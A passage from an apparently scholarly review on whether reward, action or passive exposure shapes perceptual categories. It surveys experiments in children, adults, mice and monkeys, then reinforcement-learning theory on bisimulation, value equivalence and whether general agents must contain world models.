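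Ben-Ami, Buaron and colleagues (2024), in *What the visual system can learn from the non-dominant hand*, matched the input more closely. Ten right-handed adults traced eight blob-like shapes on a tablet with their left hand. Each tracer had three yoked partners, who saw the shapes in the same order and for the same length of time. One partner watched videos of the tracer's line as it formed, one saw the finished line, and one saw only the shape. Everyone did 200 training trials on each of two days. In the test, they saw a shape for one second and then had to pick it out of all eight.

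Accuracy rose from about 46 to 66 percent, and the gain did not differ significantly among the four groups. In a second experiment, 20 adults traced with either their right or their left hand. Those using their left hand traced much less accurately, which gave them more varied lines to look at, but they improved no more than the others. So neither the movement nor the variety seemed to help. However, the task was to tell eight fixed shapes apart, and variety would be more useful for grouping different versions of one letter. Tracing a visible outline may also involve the motor system less than copying a letter freely.

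### Why the results differ

The children in Smith's study had to extend a name from a single object. One wug does not show whether height or width matters, so children could reasonably group it with tall things or with wide ones. Even a small influence could decide between the two, and the children's own movements seem to have done so. Movement should have less influence when children see several examples with the same name, because the examples show which differences do not matter. Smith's result and Li and James's are therefore compatible if action matters most when the input allows several groupings, as the weaker claim about behavior predicts.

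Variety may also help only when children can compare the examples. After copying the letters, the children in Li and James's experiment sorted their own copies and named each one. Seyll and Content used symbols without names and took each copy away as soon as the child finished it. The children in their experiment saw varied examples one at a time, with little chance to notice what the examples had in common.

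The size of the handwriting advantage also depends on what the comparison group did. Ben-Ami and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 50 studies in which handwriting had a large advantage over training such as typing, but a smaller one over looking. Typists differ from writers in much more than movement because they see uniform letters and have to search a keyboard, whereas people who only look at letters differ from writers in fewer ways. A comparison with typing therefore cannot show how much the act of writing contributes by itself.

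The timing of the tests is a less convincing explanation. Smith tested children within minutes and Li and James within the same session, while Seyll and Content waited a week before the sorting test. But their handwriting group still recognized 73.4 percent of the symbols then, compared with 55.4 percent for the typing group, so the benefits of training had not simply faded.

A delay might reveal differences that an immediate test misses. In Ben-Ami and colleagues' study, people who had traced the shapes were 24.1 percentage points more accurate a week after training than before it, while people who had seen only the shapes were 13.4 points more accurate. With ten people in each group, this gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, the motor command is probably not the cause, because people who had watched the tracers' lines form were 21.2 points more accurate after a week, and those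 who had seen the finished lines were 26.2 points more accurate.

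## Whether reward changes sensory categories or only their use

Handling an object or drawing a letter changes what a learner sees, so it is hard to tell what the action itself contributes. Reward is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can show two animals the same images and give only one water for responding correctly. If reward shapes categories, the two brains should group the images differently. Otherwise, reward should affect only how each animal uses its groups.

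### Mice that saw textures without reward

In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in mice. The mice ran on a floating ball with their heads held still, while screens around them showed virtual corridors four meters long. The walls of each corridor showed part of a photograph of a natural texture, such as leaves in one and circles in the other. A sound played at a random point in each corridor. Thirsty mice in the task group could then get water from a spout, but only in the leaf corridor. After about two weeks, they licked in anticipation mainly in that corridor.

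Another group of mice ran through the same corridors for a similar amount of time, but they were not thirsty and got no water there. They still had to run, because the corridor moved only when a mouse exceeded a certain speed, and both groups ran at similar speeds. The experiment therefore removed reward but not movement, so it can't show whether a mouse that only watched the corridors would have learned the same things.

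The researchers recorded between about 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at once, in the primary visual cortex and the higher visual areas around it. They measured how well each neuron distinguished two corridors:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ((σ₁ + σ₂)/2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average responses in the two corridors, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much its responses vary in each. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.6 and both σ values are 1, d′ is 0.4. Zhong and colleagues counted a neuron as selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction.

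After two weeks, selective neurons had become much more common in both groups in the medial higher visual areas, which lie toward the middle of the brain. This did not happen in mice that ran through corridors with plain stripes, so running in a virtual corridor was not enough to cause the increase. The number of selective neurons in the primary visual cortex hardly changed in either group.

The researchers then introduced corridors with new parts of the same photographs. Task mice licked in the new leaf corridor but not in the new circle corridor, so they had generalized from one leaf pattern to another. Their visual cortex encoded the new leaf pattern as more like the old leaf pattern than like the circles. The same was true of unrewarded mice, and even of mice that had never seen any of these corridors, so neither reward nor training had created the category of leafy textures.

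Training did create a finer distinction. The task mice eventually stopped licking in the new leaf corridor, which never provided water. Neurons that distinguished the two leaf patterns became more common in the medial areas, again in both groups, although neither pattern had any consequences for the unrewarded mice. When a third leaf pattern appeared, the visual cortex of both groups encoded it as more like the second pattern than the first, and the task mice did not lick for it.

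This is strong evidence that mice do not need reward to form such distinctions, but weaker evidence that reward cannot change them, because reward and exposure favored the same groupings. The leaf pattern that came with water was also the one the mice had seen for longest, so familiarity alone could have set it apart. A harder test would give water for leaves and bricks but not for circles and rocks, so that grouping textures by value would mean grouping patterns that look quite different.

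Reward did produce one clear difference. In the task mice, some neurons in the anterior higher visual areas became active in the rewarded leaf corridor and stopped when the water arrived. Their activity did not simply reflect licking, because it began to rise several seconds before the first lick and fell after the sound, just as licking increased. At first these neurons also responded to the second leaf pattern, especially when the mouse licked, but they stopped once the mouse had learned that this pattern brought no water. These neurons grouped the corridors by expected reward, and the unrewarded mice had no comparable signal.

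Unrewarded experience also helped later learning. In a separate experiment, 11 mice ran through textured corridors for ten days without reward, seven ran through striped corridors, and five had neither experience. All of them then learned to get water in one of two textured corridors. On the first day they had to lick for the water, only the mice that already knew the textures told the corridors apart, although all three groups did well by the end of the week. The advantage over the mice from the striped corridors was statistically significant on only one of the five days, so some of the benefit may have come from general experience with virtual corridors.

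### Mice whose visual cortex changed only with reward

Henschke, Dylda and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion in *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*, a study that also included unrewarded mice with equal exposure to the stimulus. They showed the mice, nine in each group, a single pattern of stripes for 15 minutes a day over five days. Before and after this period, they measured how many neurons in the primary visual cortex preferred stripes at that angle.

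| Reward | Did running control the motion of the stripes? | Neurons that preferred the repeated stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Water for licking in the right place | Yes | More |
| Water for licking in the right place | No | More |
| Water at random places | No | More |
| None, in a virtual corridor | Yes | No clear change |
| None, in a virtual corridor | No | No clear change |
| None, on a single screen | No | Fewer |

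The experiment varied reward and control over the scene separately, and only reward made a clear difference. The visual cortex changed even in mice that received water at random places and had no task to learn, so the presence of reward seems to have been enough. This result fits neither the view that action builds categories nor the view that exposure alone does.

Thirst and arousal could explain part of the result. The rewarded mice were short of water and ran 80 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unrewarded mice. Within each group, mice that ran more did not show larger changes, so running is an unlikely explanation. But Henschke and colleagues acknowledge that running might have strengthened the effect of reward. Thirsty mice may also be more alert.

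The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Henschke and colleagues recorded only from the primary visual cortex, whereas the main changes in the other experiment were in higher areas. They also tested the mice on a single screen, not in the corridor. In five mice that they trained further, mostly different neurons distinguished the stripes on the screen and in the corridor, and even after training only 13 percent of the neurons did so in both. Unrewarded mice could therefore have learned something in the corridor that a test on the screen missed. This would not explain the results from the mice that saw the stripes on a single screen throughout, because their test matched their training.

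The two studies' results still differ for the primary visual cortex, where reward increased the number of selective neurons in one study but not in the other. Zhong and colleagues note that earlier results also conflict on this point, and suggest that differences in the tasks or in how responses were measured could explain this.

Henschke and colleagues then trained those five mice with a second corridor, which had stripes at another angle and the same reward. The share of neurons that responded to only one of the corridors rose from 13 to 29 percent, and a decoder's accuracy at telling the corridors apart rose from 71 to 84 percent. If reward made the brain group things by value, the responses to the two patterns should have become more alike. Reward seems instead to have made more neurons respond to each pattern without merging the two. However, the corridors differed in length, so the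 mice may have had a practical reason to distinguish them.

### Category training in monkeys

The inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system important for recognizing objects, seems a more natural place to look for categories. Sigala and Logothetis (2002), in *Visual categorization shapes feature selectivity in the primate temporal cortex*, trained monkeys to sort pictures that varied in four features, only two of which mattered for the task. Neurons in the temporal cortex represented these two features more strongly than the other two.

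The study compared features within the same trained monkeys, and its abstract mentions no unrewarded group. This comparison partly controls for exposure, because the monkeys saw all four features in the same pictures, but they probably looked more closely at the features that mattered. The result therefore shows that category training can favor useful features, but it doesn't show whether reward acts directly on the visual system or only directs attention.

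Other studies of category training got different results. De Baene, Ons and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of Category Learning on the Stimulus Selectivity*, judged that design flaws in earlier studies made the conflicting findings hard to interpret, so they recorded from the temporal cortex both before and after training.

In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) taught three monkeys to distinguish eight kinds of object, including elephants, chairs and apples, and compared them with three untrained monkeys. The typical recording site in the trained monkeys was 63 percent more selective for particular objects, and in a representational similarity analysis their activity was grouped 41 percent more strongly by object. All six monkeys only looked at the images during the recordings, so these differences did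 not depend on performing the task at that moment.

A decoder could match the trained monkeys' performance using recordings from the untrained monkeys' temporal cortex, but it needed about twice as many recording sites. Sörensen and colleagues conclude that training changes the temporal cortex, but much less than it changes behavior. In a smaller comparison, with one monkey from each group, they found no significant advantage for objects that were not used in training.

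The untrained monkeys received neither the rewards nor the repeated exposure to the objects, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Given the results in mice, this is a serious limitation, because exposure without reward might have produced some or all of the same changes.

Other research on monkeys does not settle the matter. Nuo Li and James DiCarlo found that neurons in the temporal cortex learned to treat different views as the same object regardless of the size or timing of rewards. But *Mechanisms of object recognition*, a review that compares pigeons with primates, notes that this does not show reward is unnecessary, because monkeys in some of Li and DiCarlo's earlier experiments were rewarded for looking at the objects. The review also cites work by Yamashita and colleagues in which exposure alone was not enough and the animals had to learn to discriminate objects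 for reward.

### The same distinctions with different spacing

Zhong and colleagues mainly counted selective neurons, but two brains with the same number of these neurons can still arrange the same images differently. *How reward and experience shape neural population dynamics in mouse visual cortex*, a 2026 reanalysis of their data, looked for such differences between three rewarded mice and three equally exposed, unrewarded mice.

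The method describes the activity x of neuron n at time t in trial k as a sum of a few components:

x(n, t, k) ≈ u₁(n)v₁(t)w₁(k) + u₂(n)v₂(t)w₂(k) + …

In each component, u measures how strongly each neuron takes part, v measures how the activity changes within a trial, and w measures how strong the component is in each trial. If w is high in leaf trials and low in circle trials, that component distinguishes the textures.

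After learning, the method needed an average of 3 components for the rewarded mice and 4.17 for the unrewarded mice. The two largest components accounted for 90.1 percent of the variation that the method captured in the rewarded mice and 78.6 percent in the unrewarded mice. The largest components also distinguished leaves from circles in the rewarded mice, whereas the strongest distinction appeared in smaller components in the unrewarded mice.

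A simple example shows why this could matter for categories. Suppose a mouse's neural activity varies in only two directions, one for the corridor's texture and one for the mouse's position in it. In an unrewarded mouse, changing the texture from leaf to circle might move the activity by 2 units, and going from the entrance to the exit might move it by 4. The activity at the leaf entrance would then be closer to the activity at the circle entrance than to the activity at the leaf exit. If these distances were reversed in a rewarded mouse, the leaf entrance would be closer to the leaf exit. Both mice could still tell the four places apart, but each place would have a different nearest neighbor in the two mice.

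Reward might therefore change the similarity space without adding or removing any distinctions. The reanalysis found such changes in higher visual areas, while the complexity of activity in the primary visual cortex stayed about the same. However, each group had only three mice. The rewarded mice were also thirsty, and nobody recorded their whisking, sniffing or preparation to lick, all of which can affect the visual cortex. The reanalysis corrected for running speed, but this does not remove these other influences.

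### Precision where mistakes are expensive

Efficient coding predicts that a sensory system will spend most of its limited capacity on common stimuli. Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, tested whether it also takes the cost of mistakes into account. They contrasted two goals for a system that has to choose the better of two stimuli, s₁ and s₂. One is to make as few mistakes as possible, which means minimizing the average probability of error. The other is to lose as little reward as possible, which means minimizing the average of

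(probability of error) × |s₁ − s₂|

if reward rises in proportion to the stimulus. Mixing up two nearly equal options then costs almost nothing, while mixing up two very different ones is expensive. Where stimuli are rare, a system that only wants to avoid mistakes has little precision, so it will sometimes confuse options that are far apart. A system that wants reward should move some of its precision there.

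In their experiments, people saw two striped patches and chose the one whose stripes were closer to a 45-degree diagonal. Near-horizontal and near-vertical stripes were the most common, as in natural scenes. In one condition, people earned 15 Swiss francs for every correct choice. In the other, they earned between 1 and 46 francs depending on how diagonal their chosen patch was. Both conditions used the same distribution of stimuli, and average earnings were nearly equal.

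Schaffner and colleagues assumed that precision is proportional to k × f(s)^q, where f(s) is how common an angle is, k is the total capacity, and q sets how strongly precision favors common angles. Horizontal stripes were about 3.4 times as common as diagonal ones. If q were 2, people would be about 11 times as precise for horizontal stripes, but if q were 1, only 3.4 times. The two accounts therefore make different predictions:

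- If sensory codes maximize information, q should be the same in both conditions, because the stimuli are equally common in both.
- If they maximize reward, q should fall when pay depends on the angle. People should become more precise for diagonal stripes and less precise for horizontal and vertical ones.

The results favored the second prediction. When pay depended on the angle, accuracy improved more for diagonal stripes than for the others, and the estimate of q fell by 0.29 while k stayed about the same. In a separate task, people rotated a patch to match one they had just seen. After training with angle-dependent pay, their answers varied less for diagonal stripes and slightly more for horizontal and vertical ones. In a second experiment, this pattern appeared only in the parts of the visual field where people had trained. Early visual areas have separate neurons for each part of the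 visual field, so the change probably involved these areas.

The evidence is not especially strong. Several of the key tests only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers excluded 26 of 112 participants, mostly for moving their eyes or performing poorly. The study also measured precision rather than categories. Participants were paid in both conditions, so the study shows that the way rewards depend on stimuli can matter, but it doesn't show what exposure without any reward would do.

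Schaffner and colleagues also reanalyzed recordings from contrast-sensitive cells in the blowfly's retina, which had first demonstrated efficient coding. A code that maximizes reward fitted the cells' responses almost perfectly, and better than one that minimizes mistakes. But this assumes that higher contrast means more food for the fly, which nobody has measured, and the researchers call the result anecdotal.

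### Whether exposure comes first and value later

These findings suggest a compromise in which sensory areas learn from exposure and later areas regroup their output by value. This explains most of the results from the textured corridors, where the medial areas changed with or without reward and activity in the anterior areas tracked expected water. It also fits how people learn new objects. *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* (2023) found that a model with fixed visual features can predict human learning fairly accurately by adjusting only one layer that reads them. The same objects were hard for both the model and people.

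Edmund Rolls's recordings from monkeys also seem to support the compromise. In *Hippocampal Discoveries* (2024), Rolls recounts that neurons in the inferior temporal cortex kept responding to the sight of food after the monkeys had eaten their fill. Swapping the reward values of two objects did not swap the neurons' responses to them either. Rolls contrasts these neurons with the orbitofrontal cortex, a later stage of processing that does represent reward value. This shows that temporal neurons do not track an object's current value. But reward could still have helped shape their preferences during earlier learning, and those preferences could have persisted after the rewards changed.

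Several findings suggest that reward can change sensory representations themselves. The changes that Henschke and colleagues found occurred only with reward, and they were in the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. In *Conditioning sharpens the spatial representation of rewarded stimuli*, Goltstein, Meijer and Pennartz (2018) showed mice the same pattern in two neighboring parts of the visual field, only one of which signaled reward. After training, the areas of primary visual cortex that responded to the two locations were farther apart. The mice were under anesthesia when this was measured, so attention or excitement about water during the measurement cannot explain it.

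Reward can affect even earlier stages. In *Reward modulates visual responses in the superficial superior colliculus of mice*, Baruchin, Alleman and Schröder (2023) studied a structure that receives signals directly from the eye. About 20 percent of its visually responsive neurons changed their response depending on whether the mouse had received water on the previous trial. Changes in pupil size and movements such as licking did not explain the effect. But this is a temporary change in how strongly neurons respond, and it need not affect which stimuli evoke similar responses.

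Timing may matter as much as location. *Dynamic Construction of Reduced Representations in the Brain for Perceptual Decision Behavior* (2019) reports that the human occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, represents both task-relevant and irrelevant features for about the first 170 milliseconds after an image appears, and only the relevant ones after that. Schaffner and colleagues also allow that their effect could come from temporary signals sent back by later areas, without lasting changes in the sensory areas themselves.

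The compromise also requires sensory areas to pass on enough detail for later areas to regroup. Schaffner and colleagues tested this with artificial networks whose early layers could carry only limited information about the striped patches. They trained a network to make as few mistakes as possible, froze its early layers, and retrained the later ones to maximize reward. This network lost more reward than one trained for reward from the start, however large they made the later layers. The disadvantage disappeared when they let the early layers change too. Later layers therefore cannot recover distinctions that the early layers have lost. A mouse with tens of thousands of visual neurons and only a few textures to tell apart may rarely face this problem.

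## Whether an agent with many goals needs the same distinctions as a predictor

A learner with limited capacity has to give up some distinctions, and its objective determines which ones it can do without. This effect is hard to see in a mouse whose brain has far more neurons than it needs to tell a few textures apart, so we start with an invented case in which we can count every category and payoff.

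### Four foods and two categories

An animal finds four foods equally often. They score 1, 2, 8 and 9 on a scale of redness. The animal can form only two categories, and it treats everything in a category the same way.

Suppose an agent sorts four foods, with redness 1, 2, 8 and 9, into two categories, and its objective is to predict a food's redness from its category. The guess that minimizes squared error is the category's average redness. If the agent puts 1 with 2 and 8 with 9, it guesses 1.5 or 8.5 and is always off by 0.5, so its average squared error is 0.25. Every other split has an average squared error of at least 7.17.

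Now suppose its objective is reward. Food 1 is poisonous, and eating it gives a reward of −10. Eating any other food gives 1, and declining a food gives 0.

| Categories | Average squared error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {8, 9} | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| {1} and {2, 8, 9} | 7.17 | 0.75 |

With the predictor's categories, the animal can't eat food 2 without also eating the poison, so it eats neither. With the other split, it eats everything except the poison. This earns it 0.75, the most that even an animal with unlimited categories could earn, so it loses nothing by treating a pale food like two red ones.

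The two objectives conflict only because the animal has too few categories. If it had one for each food, it could predict redness perfectly and also avoid the poison.

The conflict also depends on the animal having only one use for food. Suppose it also buries some food for the winter, and the poison breaks down by then. Foods 1 and 2 keep only in dry soil, 8 and 9 keep only in wet soil, and each food buried in the right place earns 1. To do as well as possible at both tasks, the animal needs three categories: {1}, {2} and {8, 9}. A predictor limited to three categories could use the same ones, since no other set of three has a lower error. If a third task depends on telling 8 from 9, the animal needs a separate category for each food, and a predictor needs the same four to eliminate error.

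If the animal still has room for only two categories, the second task makes the predictor's split more useful. Eating and burying together yield an average of 1.5 with either split in the table. If burying is worth more than 1, the predictor's split yields a higher average.

Varied goals therefore bring the agent's distinctions closer to the predictor's, but they do not determine the distances between the foods. We could measure the distance between two foods by the largest difference in reward when the animal does the same thing with both. Food 1 is then 11 away from each of the others, because the reward for eating it is −10 instead of 1. If the reward in the third task is also 1, the other foods are 1 away from each other. Food 1 is the farthest food from food 2 by this measure, although it is the closest in redness. The tasks do not require either arrangement, because an animal that can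 tell all four foods apart can respond correctly however its brain spaces them.

### Equal rewards and equal futures

Computer scientists have a general definition of the distinctions that a reward-seeking agent needs. It applies to a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the current state and the agent's action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) calls two states bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. According to *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023), Milner and Park introduced the idea around 1980 for systems without probabilities, and Larsen and Skou extended it to probabilistic systems in 1991.

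The definition looks circular because it refers to the groups it defines. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes a procedure that avoids this by starting with all states in one group and splitting groups only when necessary.

Suppose a mouse can be in five places. A leafy corridor and a brick corridor both lead to a room with food. A second leafy corridor, with a slightly different pattern, leads to an empty room. The mouse also goes to the empty room after eating, and once there it stays. The procedure first separates the food room from the other places, because only that room gives a reward. It then separates the two corridors that lead to food from the other two places, and no further split is necessary. The leafy and brick corridors that lead to food form one category, while the second leafy corridor belongs with the empty room because the mouse will never find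 food from either.

A predictor can use the same definition if we replace the reward with what the mouse sees in each place. All five places look different, so the procedure now separates all five. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) uses a version whose outcome can include both an observation and a reward. A learner that predicts both must make every distinction that reward alone requires, and usually more. If it predicts only images, it might miss some distinctions that matter for reward, such as the difference between an edible mushroom and a deadly one that looks the same.

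Bisimulation is often too strict to be useful. If the brick corridor led to food 99 percent of the time instead of always, it would need its own category. Researchers therefore also define a distance between states s and t:

d(s, t) = the largest value, over all actions, of |difference in reward| + γ × (distance between the states they lead to)

When the next state is uncertain, the last term is the smallest average distance from matching the possible next states of s with those of t. In the example, the food room and the empty room are 1 apart. If γ is 0.9, the leafy corridor and the slightly unreliable brick corridor are 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009 apart, although they look quite different. The two leafy corridors look almost the same but are 0.9 apart, which is a hundred times farther. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that differences in where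 two states lead affect this distance only through the rewards that follow.

Without any reward, the agent would put all five places in one category. An agent with several goals needs to separate any two places that differ for at least one of its goals. A mouse that sometimes wants food and sometimes wants to scratch its back on bricks needs to separate the brick corridor from the leafy one.

### Models that only have to get values right

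Some agents plan with an internal model that predicts rewards and next states. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much of the world such a model has to get right. Let a policy π be a rule for choosing actions, and let v be a function that scores each state. A model combines them as follows:

T(v)(s) = the average of r + γv(s′) when the agent follows π from state s

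Here r and s′ are the reward and next state the model predicts. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result in every state for each policy and function in those sets.

Suppose one model predicts that a door leads to the kitchen and another that it leads to the bedroom. If the value function v scores both rooms at 5, the models are value equivalent, although at least one of them is wrong. They would no longer be equivalent if a second function, which scores the kitchen at 5 and the bedroom at 0, were also considered.

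Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as policies and scoring functions are added, until only the true model remains, and they calculate how quickly it shrinks. In a world with four states and two actions, 24 of the probabilities of moving between states can vary freely. If the policies cover both actions, two independent scoring functions leave at most 16 of them free, three leave at most 8, and four leave none. Adding policies and scoring functions is a general version of adding tasks in the food example.

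Grimm and colleagues also describe the conflict between the two objectives in general terms. Researchers usually train a model to make the observed transitions as probable as possible. When the available models are too simple to describe the world perfectly, the one that does this best may give wrong values even though another gives the right ones. Similarly, with two food categories, the best predictor earned 0.5 and a worse predictor earned the maximum.

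*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that trying many kinds of behavior is not enough for an agent with a single reward to learn the whole world. The paper considers models that only have to give the correct long-run value of each policy. Even when a model must do this for every possible policy, many different models generally qualify, and an agent can plan perfectly with any of them. If the value never depends on some part of the state, such as the background of an image, a model can predict anything about that part.

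This result applies to real systems such as MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model. Grimm and colleagues argue that training MuZero roughly amounts to making the model's values correct. Such training does little to teach the program about a background that does not affect its score. Training an agent on a variety of rewards brings its model closer to a predictor's, but varying its behavior in pursuit of one reward does not.

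### What a general agent must have learned

Many agents learn without an explicit model. They receive an observation and a goal, and a network outputs an action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if such an agent is good at enough goals, an accurate model of its world can still be calculated from its choices. They make four main assumptions:

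- The world has a finite number of states and unchanging probabilities, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. It has at least two actions.
- The agent sees the complete state and does not choose at random.
- Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as "go to the ledge, jump, and land on the far side". A goal can also offer a choice between sequences.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

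Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. With 201 steps, it is at most 0.05. An agent half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent needs about twice as many steps for the same accuracy. Rare events are a partial exception. If P is 0.01, the limit on the error for 51 steps is about 0.02, twice the probability of the event, so the agent might not have learned that the event can happen.

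The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a simulated rodent will jump a gap ten times, and each jump has a 30 percent chance of success. It can bet on at most r successes or on more than r, and its first action shows which it has chosen. With r at 2, the chance of more than two successes is about 62 percent, so a perfect agent bets on more than two. With r at 3, the chance of more than three is only about 35 percent, so it switches to betting on at most three. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model from the agent's choices alone.

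Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not extend to short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals they can achieve with their next action. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 90 and 10 percent or 51 and 49, so its choices do not reveal the probabilities. Von Uexküll's tick is a little like this agent, since each cue calls for one response and the tick never has to weigh long plans against each other.

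In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random behavior. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The researchers could still extract a fairly accurate model from the agents, and the model became more accurate as the agents became able to pursue longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one-half. It also shows that much simpler bets are enough to estimate a probability from an agent's choices. In the rodent's case, a perfect agent would rather bet on one successful jump, at 30 percent, than on four failures in a row, at 24 percent. But it would rather bet on three failures in a row, at 34 percent, than on one successful jump.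 Together, these two choices show that the chance of success is between about 28 and 32 percent.

Cifuentes also covers agents that see only part of the world, but this result is less informative than it sounds because the agent's goals still refer to the true states. The result therefore holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. If its goals refer only to what it observes, it may not need to know the underlying world. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, consider an agent that sees only part of the world but can start over. They prove that if it is optimal at a rich enough set of goals, it must encode a model that predicts its observations. Such a model comes closer to what a passive predictive model learns.

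The assumption about goals is the hardest to satisfy. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent generally cannot be good at everything in a world much larger than itself. Real agents are competent only in some places, so we should not expect their models to be equally accurate everywhere. The simulated rodent, for example, might have learned precisely how far it can jump and almost nothing about the sky.

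### Why the same knowledge can take different forms

The theorem does not settle whether a general agent and a good predictor would share categories, even though both would have to know how the world works. It assumes a list of states and goals that refer to every state on that list, so the distinctions are already in the description of the world. If we described the mouse's world with the three categories that matter for food and gave the mouse goals about only those three, the theorem would guarantee a model of three states, but it would not imply that the mouse had learned to tell leaves from bricks.

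Richens and colleagues also recover the model from the agent's behavior, not its internal activity. They point out that the theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) makes the more general point that infinitely many internal mechanisms, including a person, an AI system or a table that lists a response to every input, could produce any given pattern of responses. Knowing everything about an agent's behavior would therefore not tell us its similarity space.

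Two models can make nearly the same predictions from different representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes pairs of such models. As one scaling factor grows, both models in a pair become nearly certain of the same answers, and the difference between their predictions shrinks toward zero.

A more promising approach is to remove every distinction that makes no difference to predictions and ask what remains. Rosas and colleagues study this with transducers, machines that receive an action, produce an outcome and update an internal state at each step. Suppose a light switches between on and off whenever someone chooses "continue" and doesn't change when they choose "stay". A transducer with two states can produce this behavior, and so can one with four states in a ring, with the light on in every other state. The two machines behave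 identically, and merging the ring's opposite states turns the larger one into the smaller one.

Rosas and colleagues prove that merging states always leads to the same smallest machine for predictive transducers, though not for every kind of machine. The states of a predictive transducer contain no information about the future beyond what past actions and outcomes provide. A learner that builds its internal state only from what it has sensed and done meets this condition. The smallest machine puts two histories in the same category exactly when they lead to the same predictions for every possible series of future actions. An agent and a predictor that both capture all of the world's responses must therefore both make at least these distinctions. A system trained for one reward, or a predictor that never learns what different actions would do, may not capture all of those responses.

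Two real networks will also never learn exactly the same responses. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, asks whether machines that behave almost alike must have almost the same structure. His answer depends on the kind of machine:

| Kind of transducer | Do similar responses imply similar structure? |
|---|---|
| Standard | No. Even some that respond identically have no common structure to which all of them approximately reduce. |
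| Linear | Yes, for the smallest machines, if the differences in their responses are small enough and the world is simple enough to need only finitely many dimensions. |
| Predictive | Only if they make similar predictions after every possible history, including very rare ones. |

A linear transducer stores its state as a list of numbers, and each combination of action and outcome multiplies this list by a fixed matrix. Cifuentes considers linear transducers the most natural model of a neural network, since a network's activity is also a list of numbers. If two worlds' responses differ by at most ε, the structural error is at most 2Γε, where Γ depends on the world.

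However, the smallest linear transducer is unique only up to an invertible change of coordinates. Braun and colleagues used the same kind of change to alter the distances between a network's internal representations without altering its output. Two linear transducers could therefore make the same distinctions and still score low in a representational similarity analysis.

In work on predictive transducers, Cifuentes constructs pairs of worlds whose responses differ by less than one part in a thousand but whose smallest predictive machines are far apart. The worlds in each pair differ only in what happens after one extremely unlikely history. A predictor could therefore be almost as accurate as possible overall and still lack a category that matters greatly in a rare emergency, such as when the simulated rodent falls.

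Cifuentes sees his positive results as some theoretical support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They support the idea that networks converge on the same distinctions, but only if the networks contain structures like these and have learned nearly the same responses.

### What passive data cannot reveal

So far the predictor has had access to whatever it needed to know about the world. A passive model may not. Suppose a learner has observed a bush and a bird many times and found these frequencies:

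| | Bird calls | Bird is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Bush rustles | 40% | 10% |
| Bush is still | 10% | 40% |

Perhaps the rustling makes the bird call. The bush would then rustle half the time, and the bird would call 80 percent of the time when the bush rustles and 20 percent of the time when it does not. Or perhaps the call startles something in the bush. The bird would then call half the time, and the bush would rustle 80 percent of the time after a call and 20 percent of the time otherwise. Both explanations produce exactly the frequencies in the table, so no amount of such data can show which is right.

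Shaking the bush can show whether the rustling causes the bird's call or the call causes the rustling. The bird will call 80 percent of the time if rustling causes the call, but still 50 percent of the time if the call causes the rustling, because shaking the bush then makes no difference.

A video would often help by showing which came first, but order is not always enough to identify the cause. If a snake always rustled the bush just before alarming the bird, the rustle would come before every call without causing it, and shaking the bush would not make the bird call.

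An agent's goals can affect which categories it needs. A learner that only predicts a bird's calls can treat a rustle and a glimpse of a snake alike, because both are signs that a call is coming. A learner that wants to make the bird call has to distinguish the signs it can use to trigger a call from those that only help it predict one.

Acting does not automatically provide this knowledge, though. Richens and colleagues show that when two features of the world change together because one causes the other, an agent can perform perfectly on every goal in its environment without knowing which is the cause. It only needs to know what its own actions lead to, so an agent that cannot shake the bush doesn't need to know what shaking would do. The direction of causation starts to matter when the environment changes, for example when someone else begins to shake the bushes. Richens and colleagues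 conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

Still images had a similar limit in the color-changing worlds of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, because they cannot reveal the order in which an action changes the colors. In another experiment in the same paper, information about actions changes the representation itself. A disc moves around a square, and when it leaves on one side, it reappears on the opposite side. An autoencoder trained on still images could use four numbers to represent the disc, but it used only two, for the horizontal and vertical position.

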